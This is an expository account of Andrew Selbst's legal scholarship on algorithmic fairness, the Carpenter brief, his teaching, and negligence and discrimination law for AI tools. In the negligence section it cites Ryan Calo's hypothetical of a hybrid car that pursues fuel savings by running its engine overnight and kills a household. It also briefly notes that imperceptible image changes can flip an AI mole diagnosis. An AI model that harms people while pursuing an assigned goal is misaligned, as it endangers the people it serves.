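In January 2019 Selbst, boyd and three other co-authors presented *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper on how abstraction can mislead researchers who try to make machine learning fair. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and institutions that use it and are affected by it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness is a property of a whole system of this kind, such as a court system or labor market, and not of the software inside it. Computer scientists had begun to treat fairness as a property they could define and guarantee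 by examining a model's data and predictions, which Selbst and his colleagues called a category error.

Selbst was the lawyer in the group. Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, then at the University of Utah, are computer scientists. Janet Vertesi, of Princeton, is a sociologist of science and technology, and boyd studies how people use technology. The paper doesn't list who wrote what, but Selbst probably contributed most to its discussion of discrimination law, and Vertesi to its long section on the sociology of technology. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had done the kind of work that the group criticises. In a 2015 paper, they and other colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a mathematical measure of disparate impact, and the group points out in the 2019 paper that the rule is only the first step of the legal test.

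Their main example is a risk score that judges see soon after an arrest, when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score typically predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear in court.

The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20 out of 100 white defendants and 20 out of 100 Black defendants, and its designers guarantee that it treats the groups equally. If judges override the recommendation and release half of the flagged white defendants but only a fifth of the flagged Black defendants, 10 white and 16 Black defendants stay in jail. The guarantee covers the tool's recommendations but not the court's decisions. Similarly, an amplifier may not deliver its stated gain if somebody connects the wrong load.

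Programmers learn to value code that they can reuse, and the same software can help to predict loan defaults, bad hires or missed court dates. The portability trap is assuming that a tool that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. Even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. In a city with good public transport, a missed hearing may suggest that the defendant is avoiding the court, but in a rural county it may only mean that the defendant lacks a car. Selbst and colleagues drew on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's work on French lighting equipment and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers hadn't considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

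The formalism trap is expecting a formula to capture everything that fairness means. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that its error rates differed by race, and its maker replied that its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and in each group 60% of those it flags go on to reoffend. The tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40%, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%.

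Mathematics can't determine which comparison matters more. Selbst and colleagues argued that this depends on the setting. An employer who wrongly shortlists an applicant wastes some time on an interview, but a court that wrongly flags a defendant may keep an innocent person in jail. The law also considers how someone reached a decision. An employer who fires a worker because of race breaks the law, but firing the same worker for poor performance is generally legal.

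A risk score can also change the court that uses it, and failing to anticipate this is called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. One COMPAS question asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, which gives defendants a reason to lie. A tool's purpose may change too. A county might introduce one to reduce its jail population and then, after an election, use it to keep more people in jail.

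The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer may involve no new technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could make release the default for everyone facing a nonviolent charge, and would have much less need for a score. Selbst and colleagues suggested that designers work through the traps in reverse order, asking whether to build a tool before asking how.

Selbst and colleagues acknowledged that the approach has a limit. If a model of pretrial release has to include judges, it may also need to include police, prosecutors, bus timetables and elections, and a model that includes everything is no longer an abstraction. They called designing for every social circumstance "an overwhelming and impossible task", and recommended including at least one social element alongside the technical ones and stating which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers.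 This is sensible, but designers still have to work out which social element matters most. Deciding not to build a tool can also do harm, because judges' unaided decisions can be biased too. Selbst and colleagues therefore asked designers to compare a proposed score with the existing human process as well as with other algorithms.

### The Carpenter brief and other policy work

In August 2017 Selbst filed an amicus brief in *Carpenter v. United States* on behalf of Data & Society and fifteen scholars, including boyd. The FBI had obtained months of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant while investigating a series of robberies. The records showed roughly where he had been, because phones regularly connect to nearby masts. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, which Selbst had criticised in 2013. Hofmann, Albert and Selbst (2017), in *Data & Society,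 Fifteen Scholars File Amicus Brief in Pending SCOTUS Case*, noted that the doctrine applies to information that people "voluntarily convey" to others.

The brief argued that phone users have no real choice about revealing their location. Selbst and the sociologist Julia Ticona, another signatory, made the same case in *Wired* that November, under a headline saying that cell phones "aren't optional". People who need a phone for work or to deal with public services can't do without one, and the phone reveals their location automatically. This argument required less of the Court than Selbst's 2013 article, which proposed that judges examine the norms of each setting. A judge could accept it and still leave the third-party doctrine in place for other records.

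In June 2018 the Supreme Court did roughly that, ruling 5–4 for Carpenter and holding that police generally need a warrant for records like these. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that carrying a phone is "indispensable to participation in modern society", and he declined to extend the third-party doctrine to the location records. The Court left *United States v. Miller*, the bank records case, standing. Roberts's reasoning was close to the brief's, but there were twenty amicus briefs on Carpenter's side, according to Wikipedia's *Carpenter v. United States*, and Roberts based the point about phones on a 2014 Supreme Court decision.

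Selbst also presented his research to officials, according to his CV. In January 2018 he discussed the article with Powles at the European Commission's justice department, four months before the GDPR took effect. In April he took part in a briefing on algorithmic discrimination for the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning members of Congress. A year later he and Janet Haven of Data & Society submitted written testimony to the New York City Council for a hearing on the city's law about algorithms in public agencies.

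In October 2019 he and the law professor Michele Gilman commented on a federal proposal to change how disparate impact law applies to housing. The proposal would have given landlords and lenders new ways to defend their algorithms against discrimination claims. That August, Selbst had argued in *Slate* that the proposal would in effect encourage discrimination by algorithm.

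## Teaching and research at UCLA School of Law

Selbst began teaching law while he was still at Data & Society. In spring 2019 he led a seminar at Fordham Law School in New York as an adjunct professor, which is a part-time post. He moved to Los Angeles a year later, and UCLA Law's *Welcomes 16 New Faculty Members* includes him among the permanent and tenure-track teachers who joined between 2018 and 2021. In fall 2024, a few months after his promotion to professor, he was a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. Selbst's CV lists these courses up to that semester:

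| Course | Level | School | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torts | First-year course, 4 credits | UCLA | Spring 2020, fall 2020, fall 2021, fall 2022 |
| Torts | First-year course | Harvard | Fall 2024 |
| Information Privacy and Data Protection | Upper-level course, 4 credits | UCLA | Spring 2021, spring 2022, spring 2024 |
| Law, Technology & Society | Seminar | UCLA | Fall 2020, fall 2021, spring 2024 |
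| Governing the Algorithmic Society | Seminar | Fordham | Spring 2019 |
| Technology and Justice | Reading group, 1 credit | Harvard | Fall 2024 |

Torts, the course he has taught most often, is the law of civil wrongs. It determines when an injured person can make someone else pay, whether the injury came from a punch, a careless driver or an exploding bottle. Information privacy law governs what companies and governments may do with personal data and how well they must protect it. The seminars and the reading group are small discussion classes on how law and technology affect each other, and the Fordham one focused on algorithms.

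His courses overlap with his research, which often came first. He presented his paper on negligence and AI more than two years before he first taught torts. Since 2021 he has sat on the advisory committee of UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, which the law and engineering schools run jointly, according to UCLA Law's *Technology Law* page.

### A casebook on AI law

American law students learn largely from casebooks, which are collections of edited court opinions with notes and questions. Selbst is a co-author of a casebook on AI with Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado and Paul Ohm of Georgetown. It grew out of the readings Ohm assembled for a Georgetown course in fall 2023. In January 2024 the three posted Ohm's reading list for other teachers to use, with a warning that he would do many things differently next time.

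On the website for their book *Artificial Intelligence Law*, Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst (2026) start from the premise that the field is mature enough for a lecture course on legal rules with a final exam. They promise to emphasise cases, statutes and regulations over theory and law review articles.

In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook mocked courses on internet law by comparing them to a course on "the law of the horse". Such a course could cover horse sales, kicks and racing, but he argued that students would learn more by studying contracts and torts. The same complaint applies to AI law, and most of Selbst's own articles are about how machine learning affects an existing area of law. The best answer is probably that the same technical facts matter in different areas of law. A student who understands how a developer chooses training data can use that knowledge in a discrimination, privacy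 or malpractice case.

In May 2026 Kaminski and colleagues announced that Foundation Press would publish the book in its University Casebook Series. They planned to finish the first edition over the summer, in time for fall courses. They also posted an updated table of contents, which they still expected to change.

### A doctor and a diagnostic tool

By 2020 most writing on AI and accident law was about self-driving cars. Since these cars have no human driver who could be careless, scholars expected victims to sue the manufacturer over a defective product. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) pointed out that most AI advised people, such as doctors and financial advisers, rather than replacing them. Those people still decided what to do, so courts would still have to ask whether they had taken reasonable care. Selbst thought courts should ask this, because otherwise professionals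 could escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay.

Suppose a doctor examines a patient and finds nothing serious, but a diagnostic tool reports a rare disease. The tool is useful because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so her training gives her no good way to tell whether it is right. Selbst wrote that she has to believe it or not "almost as an article of faith". The vision system in a self-driving car is easier to check, because anyone looking out of the window can see whether the object ahead is a bus.

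If the tool is wrong, the doctor will usually find out only when the patient is harmed. When the tool recommends a treatment for a particular patient, the doctor may never find out, because even if the patient gets worse, nobody can know whether a different treatment would have worked better.

A court could ask whether it was reasonable to use the tool at all. If it was, because the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, the court can't then call the doctor careless for missing an error that no doctor could have detected. Making her pay anyway would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Selbst concluded that the doctor must be liable either for all such errors or for none, and he thought courts were unlikely to hold her liable for all of them.

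He described this as a problem of foreseeability, since negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. But he rejected the usual version of this concern, including a scenario imagined by the law professor Ryan Calo. In it, a hybrid car learns to save fuel by starting each day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Selbst considered this unrealistic for a machine that can only drive. He compared the car with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo made one move so strange that an expert took it for an error, but the program did not try to avoid losing by acting outside the game.

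Similarly, one would expect a faulty diagnostic tool to produce wrong diagnoses and hurt patients. Selbst accepted that current doctrine would probably treat this harm as foreseeable. But the doctor can't foresee which diagnosis will be wrong, and he argued that in practice this breaks the link between her choices and her responsibility just as thoroughly.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Selbst wrote that every AI product on the market had a specific, limited purpose, and that unexpected kinds of harm might become a problem if AI grew more general and autonomous. Companies now sell general-purpose agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, so Calo's car seems less far-fetched than it did in 2020.

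### What the doctor can check

It can help if people can see how a tool reaches its predictions. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues studied a model that used a hospital's past records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In those records, patients with asthma died less often, probably because they notice breathing trouble early and hospitals treat them urgently, so the model rated them as lower risk. A doctor who relied on that rating to send them home would endanger them. The researchers found the problem because they had built the model so that people could read it.

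Selbst thought that a doctor who saw such a pattern and still followed the model could be liable for malpractice. But seeing a link between pneumonia and skin cancer would not help her. He and Barocas had described this problem with unintuitive models in 2018. Experience may partly solve it. Staff at Duke University's hospitals who worked with a tool for detecting sepsis gradually developed new intuitions about it.

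People's attention is also limited. Software that warns of dangerous drug combinations often produces so many alerts that doctors stop reading them. It also keeps a record of ignored alerts that a patient's lawyer can use. A court could insist that a reasonable doctor reads every alert, or accept that ordinary doctors can't. Selbst thought both positions were defensible. Fewer doctors would use the software under the strict standard, while more injured patients would go without compensation under the lenient one.

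Selbst didn't predict which standard courts would choose. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an instant. The law may therefore be too harsh on users in some cases and too lenient in others.

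Researchers have also shown that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make an AI system change its diagnosis of a mole. There is no settled standard for deciding whether a doctor should have guarded against an attacker who makes a cancerous mole look harmless to the tool.

### Patients without a claim

Selbst's most troubling example is a tool that improves diagnosis greatly for men but only slightly for women, which is plausible because medical research has often included too few women. Suppose that among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with a disease, doctors working alone miss it in 100 women and 80 men, and that a reasonable doctor would have caught every case. All 180 patients have a malpractice claim. With the tool, doctors miss the disease in 95 women and 40 men. Using the tool is reasonable because it is safer for both sexes, and the doctors can't tell which results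 are wrong. Nearly as many women as before go undiagnosed, but they can no longer recover damages from their doctors. Negligence law also doesn't address the widening gap between the sexes, because it imposes no duty to distribute safety fairly.

These patients may have more options than the example suggests. Selbst assumed that the choice to use the tool was reasonable and largely set aside claims against manufacturers. In his example, the manufacturer may have tested only the tool's overall accuracy. A court might decide that a hospital should have asked for separate results for women, or that the manufacturer should have produced them. But either claim would be harder to prove than an ordinary malpractice case because the manufacturer would hold much of the evidence.

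Negligence law usually adapts to new machines as people learn how those machines fail. Selbst doubted that it would adapt to AI without help. Companies keep their products' errors secret, tools trained on local data may fail differently in each hospital, and the technology may change before courts understand the last version. He suggested requiring developers to build systems that people can interpret, creating a public collection of failures, and paying outsiders to find more of them.

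He also favored a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price to match the required care to the risk. A doctor could order an extra test based only on the tool's recommendation, but would need evidence that someone had validated the tool before prescribing a powerful drug. A doctor could not justify giving thalidomide to a pregnant woman on any machine's recommendation.

Other scholars, such as Lior (2024), have more faith in tort law. *Holding AI Accountable* argues that tort doctrines are "inherently flexible" and have always coped with new inventions. Selbst agreed that adaptation is normal, so the disagreement is about whether courts can get the information they need to adapt. Courts could learn from train crashes because everyone could see them, but they can't learn much from a misdiagnosis that nobody recognises as a software error.

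One way around the doctor's ignorance is to judge the tool by its record. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that an algorithm should count as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Suppose doctors harm 8,000 of 100,000 patients by misdiagnosing them, and AI systems harm 2,000 of another 50,000. The combined rate is about 6.7%, so a system with a rate of 7% would be negligent even though it does better than the average doctor. The standard would also get stricter as better systems spread. But a patient injured by a system with a 5% rate would still get nothing, which was the outcome that worried Selbst.

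In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers the developers of autonomous agents, who may say that nobody could have foreseen an injury because it happened in a novel or obscure way. Abungu argues that accepting this excuse misplaces responsibility. The argument is stronger against developers than it would be against Selbst's doctor, because a developer can test a system thousands of times before releasing it, while the doctor sees only one result. The argument may also give the patient someone other than the doctor to sue.

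### Assessments, broken products and black boxes

In May 2019 Selbst and Kaminski wrote in the *New York Times* about a bill in Congress that would have made large companies assess whether their algorithms discriminate. He examined that approach at length in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Such assessments depend on information that only the companies have, and he expected the profit motive and fear of lawsuits to make them less effective at first. He still supported them because even imperfect records would help regulators learn what to require next.

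*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which Selbst wrote with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and Aaron Horowitz, starts from the observation that many AI products don't work. The four argued that policymakers often debate whether a system is ethical before anyone has established that it works as advertised. Consumer protection and product safety law already offer ways to deal with products that fail.

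Selbst, Kumar and Suresh Venkatasubramanian then applied the 2019 fairness paper's argument about abstraction to court cases in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024). They argued that courts should treat the boundary a developer draws around its product as a choice, and ask whether it was a good one. For example, a vendor might describe a diagnostic tool as a program that takes in a scan and returns a diagnosis. That description omits whether a doctor can check the result, and so makes checking it the doctor's responsibility. Judges can often evaluate such a choice without understanding the code.

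### Discrimination as a kind of tort

Selbst had already compared negligence with discrimination law near the end of his 2020 article. He observed that without the business necessity defense, even an employer with a perfect test of merit would be liable for inequality it hadn't created. The defense limits liability to employers who are in some sense at fault. In 1978, the legal scholar Alan Freeman had criticised this way of thinking as the "perpetrator perspective", because under it a harm is recognised only once a wrongdoer has been found.

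In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discrimination Injury* (2025), Selbst argued that the real difficulty in dealing with discriminatory AI is that American discrimination law works like tort law. It aims to remedy individual injuries that someone is to blame for, rather than to make society more equal. Scholars had spent the previous decade asking whether particular statutes could deal with the problem.

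It is also an odd kind of tort, because it never clearly defines the injury. A broken leg is an injury whether or not anyone was careless, and a court can consider fault separately. People disagree about what exactly the harm of discrimination is, so courts instead ask whether the defendant made a decision improperly. If not, then legally no discrimination took place and nobody was injured.

This view fits a manager who rejects an applicant, but it fits AI badly. When a call center buys a hiring program, the vendor has already built it, a consultant may set the passing score, and a recruiter applies it months later, so no single person makes the whole decision. The program also can't be legally discriminatory before anyone uses it, because on this view discrimination happens only when somebody uses the program improperly.

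Selbst concluded that the call center's liability would depend largely on whether a court blamed it for failing to compare products or fix the one it bought. He thought this was uncertain, since a typical employer knows little about software and probably bought the program on a promise that it was fair. He also concluded that discrimination law can't pressure the developers, who are best placed to solve the problem. He therefore proposed adding consumer protection, product safety and products liability law, which deal with harmful goods on the open market. This extends the case he and Barocas made for the FTC in "Unfair Artificial Intelligence".

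He now places much more weight on the companies that make the technology than he did in the 2020 article, where he warned against letting professionals shift their responsibility to manufacturers. The two positions are compatible, because he wanted the new claims to supplement discrimination law, under which employers would remain answerable.

His conclusion about developers may prove too pessimistic. In 2024 the federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let the plaintiff argue that Workday, a software vendor, had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. If that theory succeeds, discrimination law will apply to at least some of the companies that Selbst thought it did not cover.
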